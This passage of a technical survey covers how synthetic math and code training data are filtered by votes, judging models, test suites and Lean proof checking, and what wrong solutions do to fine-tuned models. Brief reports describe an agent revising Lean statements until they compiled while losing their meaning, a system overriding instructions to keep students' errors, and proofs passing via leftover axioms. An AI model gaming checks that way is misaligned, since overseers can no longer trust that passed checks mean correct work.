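The labels in the consistent subset were more accurate on every test, but their accuracy varied widely. On AIME 2024, 17 of the 18 labels were right, while on AIME 2025 only 13 of 17 were. A developer without reference answers would not know which case applied. The result for GPQA Diamond is better than Ding's for the same model, which suggests that the reliability of agreement depends on the prompt and the threshold as well as the model.

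Votes are more reliable on easier problems, so Chen and colleagues have the model write simpler problems related to a hard one, instead of voting on the hard problem itself. They keep the simpler problems on which at least six of eight attempts agree, and the worked solutions to these then guide training on the hard problem. Claude Opus 5 judged 78% of the problems kept for training to be well-posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of the rejected ones. The rate for the kept problems was about as high when the vote on the original hard problem was wrong or unusable.

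The judge was also a model, although it solved 93.5% of a set of the harder problems with known answers. It classed only 37% of the rejected problems as well-posed, which suggests that filtering by agreement removed many ill-posed problems as well as wrong answers. But it also classed about 13% of the problems that passed as ill-posed, and no number of votes could have produced a correct label for those.

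## What judging models, test suites and proof checkers catch and miss

A majority vote compares only final answers, while other verifiers examine more of the problem-solution pair. A judging model reads the solution, a test suite runs it, and a proof checker checks each step of a formal version. Each misses some wrong pairs, and the number left depends partly on how many there were at the start.

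### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 pairs, 20% of them wrong, and a filter keeps 90% of the right pairs and 30% of the wrong ones. The filter keeps 7,200 right pairs and 600 wrong ones, so 7.7% of the kept pairs are wrong. If the problems are harder and 60% of the generated pairs are wrong, the same filter keeps 3,600 right pairs and 1,800 wrong ones, an error rate of 33%.

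In general, let *w* be the share of wrong pairs before filtering, *a* the share of wrong pairs that the filter keeps, and *k* the share of right pairs that it keeps. Then:

wrong share after filtering = *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*k*)

The filter multiplies the ratio of wrong to right pairs by *a*/*k*. Here *a*/*k* is 1/3, so a ratio of 1 to 4 becomes 1 to 12, and a ratio of 3 to 2 becomes 1 to 2. To cut the share of wrong pairs from 60% to 5%, a filter that keeps 90% of the right pairs could keep only about 3% of the wrong ones.

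A filter can therefore be equally accurate on hard and easy problems and still leave a much higher error rate in the hard training set. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. By this measure, the filter can even look more useful on hard problems. In the example, the gain is 12 percentage points for the easier problems and 27 for the harder ones, although the harder set ends up with over four times the error rate.

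A second filter of the same quality would reduce the 33% to about 14% if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. If it accepted the same wrong pairs as the first, it would remove none of them.

### How accurate judging models are

A judging model receives a problem and a solution, sometimes with a reference solution or a marking scheme, and returns a verdict or a grade. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Its measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. The judges scored between 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The filter in the example scores 80% by this measure, which is realistic for such proofs.

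The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the larger ones but accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average. Naik and colleagues describe two ways judges missed errors. Some repeated the flawed argument and approved it. Others supplied a missing justification themselves and then credited the proof with it.

The prompt made a large difference. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking led models to reject many correct proofs. Another used the second kind of failure by telling the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors with a set of 12 prompts, compared with 108 with the strictest single prompt. But these 12 prompts also led to the rejection of up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A more balanced rule accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 calls approved it, and raised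 Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Judges do better with a reference solution, which a newly generated problem lacks. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people inserted errors into solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Agreement between two experts was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalizes large differences in grade more heavily. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The models often graded too generously. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave about 1.4 points too many on average.

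When nearly every solution is wrong, many of the solutions that an accurate judging model accepts can be wrong too. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a trial in which GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 rejected 41 (85%) but accepted the other seven. Neither a reference solution nor a vote over five judgments solved the problem. *LemmaBench* (2026) used research-level lemmas, of which models could prove only 7% to 12.3%. Experts read 44 proofs that a judging model had accepted and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model had written the proofs.

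Judging models can also go wrong when the problem itself is faulty. One task in *QEDBENCH* (2026) was to prove an "if and only if" statement that is false in one direction. Some solvers gave a counterexample, and judging models marked them down for not proving the statement. In another task, human graders gave zero to "proofs" of a false statement in algebra, while judging models rewarded them. On the tank problem from the first section, such a judge might accept 66.7 minutes and reject the answer that the tank never fills.

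### Errors that look right to the judge

Better generators make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and judges. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. If 20% of solutions were wrong, a judge that rejected 17% of the wrong ones and kept every right one would lower the error rate only to about 17%.

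Problem difficulty mainly affected how many correct solutions the judges accepted. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so their own mistakes led them to reject correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. A filter may therefore remove correct solutions to hard problems, which have few to begin with.

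These models are old, but *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern for three stronger ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors in solutions by Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini had the most trouble spotting errors in its own solutions. GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so this result alone doesn't show that Gemini is biased towards its own work.

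*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two explanations, though for questions about medical images rather than mathematics. Six models judged the same wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts 30% of comparable wrong answers by other models would therefore accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

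Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine tasks and found that judges also favored wrong answers from their own model family. Judges were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more closely it resembled their own. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving problems, since 96% of the Qwen3 outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek outputs contained phrases such as "let me check".

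Judges from a different model family than the generator brought the largest gains, which is a good reason not to use the generator as its own judge. But another company's model is not fully independent either, because strong models tend to share errors.

### Training a dedicated verifier

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to judge their own solutions also became better at judging other models' solutions.

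*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system for proofs. Experts scored a sample of generated proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score the proof. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so scoring a proof 0 when the expert had given it 0.5 earned a reward of 0.5.

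A verifier can still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before.

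The two models could then label new proofs without human help:

1. The verifier analyses a proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority of its checks must confirm the fault.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a real fault, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

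In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. Experts gave the finished model's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. One model wrote and checked the proofs for that test, and its proof of every problem it fully solved passed all 64 checks.

That is strong evidence that trained verification can work, but the rating of 0.96 measures whether the reported faults are real, not how many faults the verifier overlooks. The labelling procedure also gives full marks to a flawed proof if no analysis reports the flaw. With 64 analyses, at least one would almost certainly find a flaw that each had an independent 70% chance of missing, but all 64 would miss a flaw that the verifier could not recognise at all.

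Another kind of trained verifier, a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. In principle it can catch wrong reasoning behind a right answer, but it needs reliable labels for the steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several such models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step. A model trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly, and the best one was trained on a large set of step annotations.

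Process reward models also did little to improve other judges. Ospanov and colleagues had each judge grade a solution 16 times and used a reward model, instead of a vote, to choose among the gradings. They tried two process reward models. At best, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts rose from 0.45 to 0.50. Kimi K2.5's agreement fell from 0.28 to 0.15 with one model and 0.12 with the other.

### Tests that share the solution's mistake

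For programs, a pipeline can run the solution instead of asking a model to judge it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines code hallucinations as output that looks plausible and has valid syntax but is factually wrong, does not run or does not match what the user intended. Running a program shows whether it crashes or calls a function that doesn't exist. Checking whether it performs the intended task requires tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. If the same model writes the solution and the tests, both can contain the same misreading of the task.

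Suppose a task says, "Orders over $100 get a 10% discount", and the model reads "over" as "at least". Its program discounts an order of exactly $100. Its tests might check that a $50 order costs $50, that a $200 order costs $180 and, to cover the boundary, that a $100 order costs $90. The program passes all three, although the $100 order should cost $100. A correct program would fail the third test, so the filter would keep the wrong solution and reject a right one.

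More tests help find ordinary bugs. If a bug affects a fraction *r* of inputs, *n* random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a bug that affects 1% of inputs, the probability is about 10% with 10 tests, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. The discount error affects only one amount, exactly $100. If the tests use random amounts up to $200, in whole cents, 500 tests have about a 2.5% chance of including it. A test at $100 exposes the error only if its expected output comes from a correct reading of the task.

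An audit of X-Coder's tests found an error rate of 12.7%. At that rate, only about 26% of ten-test suites would be entirely correct if errors were independent. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in vague tasks. But X-Coder chooses expected outputs by majority vote among candidate solutions, which cannot remove a misreading that most of them share.

If a solution and its tests share a misreading of the task, only tests from another source can expose it. A person could write those tests, or a different model that sees the task but not the solution. For some tasks, a slow program that tries every possibility can compute the expected outputs, though its author must also read the task correctly.

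Code can also check mathematics. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the steps of each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that answer gets more weight in the majority vote that sets the training label. A Qwen3-4B model trained on these labels scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.4% after training on labels from unweighted votes. On the easier MATH-500, the scores were 89.5% and 88.4%.

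This method is good at catching arithmetic slips, but it can repeat a reasoning error. For the tank problem, a program that followed the faulty solution would calculate 200 ÷ (15 − 12) and confirm the answer of 66.7 minutes. Simulating the water level minute by minute from the original flow rates would instead show that the tank stays empty.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so checking the steps does not depend on a judging model's uncertain verdict. But a pipeline that starts from a problem in ordinary language must first translate it into Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement,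 but not that the statement matches the original problem.

An ill-posed problem can become a theorem that is easy to prove, as the tank problem shows. Suppose it is translated into Lean with the time *t* as a natural number, (12 − 15) × *t* = 200 as an assumption, and *t* = 66, the faulty answer in whole minutes, as the statement to prove. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 12 − 15 is 0 and the assumption becomes 0 = 200. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that *t* = 66, or that *t* = 7. Such a theorem is called vacuously true. Using real numbers and requiring *t* to be at least 0 would not help, because −3*t* = 200 would still be impossible.

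Other mistranslations make a statement false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The formal version must say that the set is not empty, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. Without that condition, the statement is false, so a pipeline cannot prove it and might discard a good problem as too hard. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two proving models 20 unprovable benchmark statements, and neither proved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model proved three and the other proved two.

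A translation can also be true but weaker than the original statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system that proves theorems in Lean, solved an open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

### How often translations go wrong

The following figures come from different kinds of material and different definitions of a fault.

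| Material | Finding |
|---|---|
| Graduate-level analysis, in a pilot for *The Faithfulness Gap* | 19% of translations changed the meaning |
| 198 university-level statements that a GPT-5.2 agent translated into valid Lean | At least 27% were wrong, according to human reviewers |
| 5,000 translated problems, from grade school to undergraduate level | A judging model removed 34% as unprovable because of translation errors |
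| 1,155 steps from students' proofs | Experts found 2% of correct steps and 19% of incorrect steps mistranslated |

The second row comes from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026). The agent could test whether its Lean statements compiled (whether Lean accepted them as well-formed) and revise those that did not. Of the 227 statements, 87.2% eventually compiled, but only 57.7% also passed a check by two judging models that compared them with the originals.

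Letting the model test and revise its translations caused many of the errors. Without any tools, 54 statements compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. When Zhang and colleagues added only feedback from Lean, 203 compiled, and the judges rejected 76. The model produced many more good translations, but it also revised some statements until they compiled but no longer kept their original meaning. In one case, a condition about loops in a region became one that always holds, because the translation never used the loop it mentioned.

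The last row, from *LeanSide* (2026), matters more for filtering. A student had left out a transpose and multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes. The Lean translation could not compile until the system restored the transpose, which it did despite instructions to preserve students' mistakes. Lean then checked a corrected step instead of the student's own. Such translation errors are most common in wrong solutions, where they do the most harm.

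Newer models seem to translate much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Without tools, they translated 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, into code that compiled. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these translations. Two newer models reviewed the rejections and classified only four as real translation errors, but they did not review the translations GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the statements may have been in the models' training data.

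This result illustrates how, as generators improve, good data makes up a larger share of what an unchanged filter rejects. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of the judge's rejections are justified, but if only 1% are bad, just 8% are.

### How to find mistranslations

Programs can find some faults without judging what a statement means. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for risky patterns in Lean, such as subtraction that might stop at zero, and that search for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. On 13 versions of five benchmarks, the programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved that something was wrong in 398 cases. Many of the versions overlap, so these counts are not a defect rate. A search for contradictory assumptions should catch the tank statement, but it would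 not reveal that a translation had dropped half of the question.

Language models can look for such omissions. On 92 problems chosen for their known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The 552 checks cost $6.86, or about a cent each. The model is therefore useful for choosing which statements a person should examine, but a pipeline that discarded everything it flagged would lose many good statements.

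Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule, which accepts a translation only if it compiles and gets at least 9 out of 10 from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a random sample of Aristotle's translations, human reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 the rule accepted and 10 of the 13 outputs it rejected.

Another check is to try to derive two translations of the same problem from each other in Lean. This worked for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations. The other 70 pairs may still be equivalent, since the search may have missed a proof. The comparison also won't catch a condition that both translations omit.

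A high number of steps can be a warning sign of a bad translation. Among agents with feedback from Lean, 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps satisfied the judges, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

Even when the formal statement is faithful, the pipeline must confirm that the kernel checked the proof. A bug in older versions of Lean let proofs appear to succeed without that check, and it affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a corrected version. They also recommend listing the axioms behind every proof, because a model can "prove" a statement by citing an assumption that someone left in the file.

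Lean also doesn't check whether a problem is worth learning from. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the source of the data in the table's third row, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write theorems for another to prove. When they trained the first model only for difficulty, over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or". Lean could check the proofs, but the theorems did little to help the second model.

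### Cost and reach

| Check | Main cost | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Judging model | One or more model calls per solution | Any written solution |
| Test suite | Reliable expected outputs | Programs, and calculations that a program can repeat |
| Proof checker | Translation and a complete formal proof | Mathematics that someone can state in the checker's language |

Judging models can be used more widely than test suites or proof checkers, but reliable judgments can be expensive in bulk. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found the best judges too expensive for checking proofs on a large scale. The cheaper models it tried, including GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' proofs. Repeated checks multiply the cost. Naik and colleagues' panel needs 12 calls per proof, and the Putnam proofs took 64 each.

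Running tests and checking finished Lean proofs usually takes much less work than figuring out what the tests should expect or producing the formal statement and proof.

Answers to factual questions are harder to filter because tests and proof checkers seldom apply. Lu and colleagues found that judging models helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles and less on questions that depend on knowledge. A judging model can check a completed Sudoku against the rules even if it can't solve the puzzle, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong date unless it has learned the correct one or can look it up.

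## What wrong solutions do to a model trained to imitate them

Every filter lets some wrong solutions through, and in supervised fine-tuning the student then learns to reproduce them token by token. One would expect its accuracy to suffer. Several experiments have found surprisingly little damage, but others have found a great deal. (Wrong labels used as rewards work differently, because the student then writes its own solutions.)

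### Training on wrong answers alone

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three kinds of solution: human-written, generated with a correct final answer, and generated with a wrong final answer. Gemma-2-27B-IT generated 64 solutions to each training problem. When a problem had both correct and wrong solutions, the researchers picked one of each at random.

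They used GSM8K, MATH, MBPP (a set of short Python programming tasks) and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 86 − 50 + 63 − 42 makes 57. Countdown has no human-written solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "before training" column gives accuracy with the better of two prompts, one without worked examples and one with four. Dashes mark combinations without a score.

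| Task | Student | Before training | Human solutions | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | – | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
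| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

On every task with human solutions for comparison, Gemma and Llama did better after training on wrong answers than after training on the human solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so only on the programming tasks.

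However, the human solutions that the wrong ones beat were a weak baseline. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B and Llama trained on human solutions did no better than the same models untrained with four examples in the prompt. Training on the wrong solutions produced gains over the untrained model that ranged from 2 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B on MATH to 20 for Llama on GSM8K.

The scores are also the highest that each model reached on the test problems during training, so they overstate performance for all three kinds of data. Llama's average scores on MATH are slightly different, at 15% after training on wrong answers and 17% after training on human solutions. The order is more certain for Gemma-2-2B, whose mean scores over five repetitions on MATH were 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong answers and 22.3% with correct ones.

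On GSM8K, two students even seemed to do slightly better when trained on wrong solutions than on correct ones. But the generator seldom failed on these problems, so each training set had only 594 solutions. The wrong solutions came from problems that the generator sometimes failed, while the correct ones were a random sample. The small difference may be because the wrong solutions were for harder problems.

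*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative comparison, on a larger scale, between right and wrong solutions from the same generator. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of these solutions, 22,222 had correct answers and 25,778 had wrong ones. On five mathematics tests, student models trained only on the solutions with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the solutions with correct answers. Their improvement over the untrained model was 94.7% as large.

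The wrong set was 16% larger, which is unlikely to matter much. It probably also contained more solutions to hard problems, since a generator tends to get those wrong. If a model learns more from hard problems, this could have offset some of the harm.

### What a wrong solution can teach

A solution with a wrong answer may be mostly right. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, then loses half of one bag. The generator correctly calculated that each bag held 6 kilos and that the half-empty bag had 3 left. It then counted the three intact bags as 3 kilos each and answered 12 instead of 21. A student model trained to imitate this solution learns from three good steps and one bad one.

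The researchers read 20 wrong-answer solutions from two generators and found only minor problems in 13. They also found faulty reasoning in six of 20 solutions with correct answers. The samples are tiny, but they suggest the two training sets differed less in their steps than in their final answers. The K2 team made the same argument for leaving most of its data unverified.

Fine-tuning can also bring out an ability that the student already has. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on wrong solutions and then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, nearly the 36.4% it reached after training on correct solutions. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen. In another experiment, the researchers selected problems that a model could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. Training on solutions to these problems also improved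 its scores on other tests, although the problems could have taught it little new mathematics.

Yu and colleagues conclude that student models mainly learn how to work through a problem, such as by breaking it into parts and keeping up a long derivation. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) cites an earlier result that fits this view, in which shuffling or deleting steps did more harm than wrong final answers. It also cites Lippmann and Yang, whose students improved when trained on solutions with wrong answers but improved more when trained on correct ones.

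### Closeness to the student's own writing

Chandra and colleagues' second reason why generated solutions beat human ones is that they are closer to what the student would have written. One measure of closeness is the student's cross-entropy loss on the solutions before it trains on them. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, this was 0.86 for human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 for generated ones. On a typical token, the student gave the human text a probability of about 42% and the generated text about 57%.

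To test the idea, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without changing their logic. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, the larger model's best result from any training set. However, the paraphrases were only slightly closer to the student by the researchers' own measure, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), which fell about 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. Something else about the paraphrases, such as a more explicit layout, may have helped.

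Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) give further evidence for closeness in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then had a fine-tuned model write new solutions to the same problems, kept those with correct answers and trained the original model on them. This was as effective as doubling the number of problems from the stronger models. Even with one solution per problem, the self-written set gave slightly better results.

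Toshniwal and colleagues got a seemingly contradictory result. With the same number of solutions per question, Llama-3.1-8B-Base scored 37.9% after training on solutions by the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 30.1% after training on its own. But their small model wrote its solutions before any fine-tuning, whereas Setlur and colleagues' model had already learned from GPT-4 and Gemini. Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that the weak model's solutions more often reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Training on solutions close to the model's own seems to help when those solutions are also good.

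Two papers from 2026 support similar conclusions. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that shifts training towards the parts of a teacher's reasoning that the student can reliably reproduce. The method cut the share of traces with a right answer but flawed reasoning from 26% under ordinary fine-tuning to 11% on OlympiadBench, and from 20% to 7% on MATH. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) used a larger student, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, which learned more from its own explanations of given answers than from a stronger model's, even when it had first rewritten the stronger model's explanations in its own words.

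### Filters that gained nothing

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that removing wrong solutions was not worth the effort. The paper describes the OpenThoughts project, which included more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training data. To test answer filters, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 solutions, applied a filter and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the solutions that remained. The table shows the results for mathematics data.

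| Filter | Average score on mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (all 63,200 solutions) | 65.6 |
| Random half | 64.8 |
| Remove long paragraphs | 64.5 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 63.7 |
| Remove non-English answers | 63.1 |
| Keep answers approved by a GPT model | 61.4 |

The unfiltered set was twice as large, but a random half of it did almost as well, so size does not explain the result. The solutions that a GPT model had approved produced a worse student than the random half. The standard errors are about 1 point, so the difference is probably real. Perhaps the GPT model rejected many correct solutions to hard problems, as such judges often do. In code and science, some filters beat random selection, but none clearly beat using the full set.

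The project therefore released its final dataset of 1.2 million examples without filtering the answers. Filtering the questions helped much more, and the best filters raised average scores by 4 to 6 points over choosing questions at random. DeepSeek-R1 was also a strong model at the time, so there may have been few wrong answers to remove.

Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier tried filtering out solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. A judging model and a reward model removed 6% to 12% of 128,000 solutions, depending on the settings. The student's accuracy on MATH was 43.6% without a filter and between 43.0% and 43.8% with one. The filters were imprecise: only about 60% of a small sample of rejected solutions were wrong.

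To avoid that problem, the researchers deliberately added wrong solutions. With at least 256,000 examples, the student lost little or no accuracy when up to 20% of them had wrong answers. In a second version, they attached correct solutions to unrelated questions, and the student still did well when 40% of the pairs were mismatched in this way. But a set of 256,000 with 20% wrong still contains about 205,000 correct solutions, and removing a fifth of such a large set has little effect on accuracy anyway. The experiment shows that the student could still learn from the correct solutions when a minority were wrong, but not that the wrong ones were useful.

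Wrong solutions can be useful when correct ones are scarce. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct solutions and got an average accuracy of 20.4%. Adding 2,560 wrong ones raised it to 26.4%. The gain shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. The combined set had six times as many examples as the correct solutions alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong solutions, but a developer with only 512 correct solutions would still be better off adding the wrong ones.

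In *Synthesis by Design*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that adding pairs their checks had rejected appeared to improve accuracy on MATH. They did not hold the size of the dataset fixed either. Many of the rejected pairs had sound arithmetic, and GPT-4o often rejected them because somebody in the story worked or ate an implausible amount.

More recent papers also report gains from including wrong solutions. In *Stepwise-Querying*, student models trained on unfiltered solutions beat those trained only on solutions with correct answers. The method in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) adds selected wrong attempts to the training data, with more for problems that have varied or informative errors. It outperformed training on correct solutions alone, including on recent competition problems.

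### Where correctness matters

On Countdown, training on correct solutions gave 34% to 38% accuracy, about twice the 16% to 21% from training on wrong ones. The same generator wrote both sets, and each had 7,131 solutions, so differences in size or closeness probably don't explain the gap.

The hard part of Countdown is finding the right combination, which a wrong solution never does. In one wrong solution, the target is 57 and the numbers are 50, 42, 63 and 86. The generator subtracts 42 from 86, writes that 63 − 6 would make 57 although it has no 6, and ends with an expression that equals 31. A student model can't learn how to complete a search from this, but it can learn the format and the rules, which may be why wrong solutions still helped somewhat.

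Chandra and colleagues also told the generator to solve MATH problems with invented formulas and incorrect reasoning at every step. Asked how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons, it multiplied the ratio by the square root of 24, later divided by the cube root of 4, and got 9.26 instead of 3. To measure the effect of such solutions, the researchers mixed them with ones that had correct answers and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixture.

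| Training data | Accuracy on MATH | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% fully flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% fully flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% fully flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% fully flawed | 8% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |

Two of these sets consist entirely of solutions with wrong answers, but training on one produced a score of 19%, while training on the other, whose solutions were fully flawed, produced 8%. The untrained model scored 12% without examples in the prompt, so the fully flawed solutions made it worse. All the sets were about equally close to the student, so closeness cannot make up for bad steps.

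Even when a quarter of the solutions were fully flawed, the model's score fell by 5 points, much more than Toshniwal and colleagues saw with 20% wrong answers. The flaws here were more severe, and the training set had thousands of examples instead of hundreds of thousands.

*OptiMind* (2025) goes beyond ordinary mathematics problems and trains a model to turn descriptions of planning problems into equations that a program can optimise. The base model scored 68.2. Fine-tuning on the original training data lowered this to 57.9, while the full method, which cleaned the data and added hints about common mistakes, raised it to 81.7. How much of the difference came from cleaning the data is unknown. Still, the drop below the base model shows that imitating poor data can make a model worse.

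### Isolated slips and spreading errors

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, distinguish between errors that stay where they are and errors that affect later steps. They call the first kind static noise and the second dynamic noise. Both are easy to see in the solvable version of the tank problem, where 15 litres flow in and 12 drain out each minute:

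- An isolated slip: 15 − 12 = 4; 200 ÷ 3 ≈ 66.7 minutes. The next step ignores the mistake.
- A spreading error: 15 − 12 = 4; 200 ÷ 4 = 50 minutes. The next step uses it.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a very small model, on 20,000 worked calculations at a time. A program wrote out every step and introduced errors at a chosen rate. To create isolated slips, it changed random digits after finishing the calculation. The model still learned addition perfectly when 70% of the digits in every example were wrong, but failed completely at 90%.

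This is less surprising given that the right digit can remain the most common one even when most digits are changed. If each change produces a different digit at random, at a rate of 70% the right digit still appears 30% of the time, and each of the nine wrong digits less than 8%. Over thousands of examples, the right digit stands out. At 90%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the examples no longer show which one is right. Havrilla and Iyer add that the model can look back at several earlier steps, so it doesn't have to rely on any one of them.

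To create errors that spread, the program changed numbers during the calculation and continued with the changed values. Error rates above 50% destroyed performance on every task. When the task was to find the median of a list, the model could no longer learn to divide by two reliably once the error rate passed 30%.

The two rates are not directly comparable, because a spreading error also affects steps the program does not count as changed. Spreading errors also made some traces much longer. But they leave the model with fewer sound steps to look back at, so Havrilla and Iyer recommend removing such examples first.

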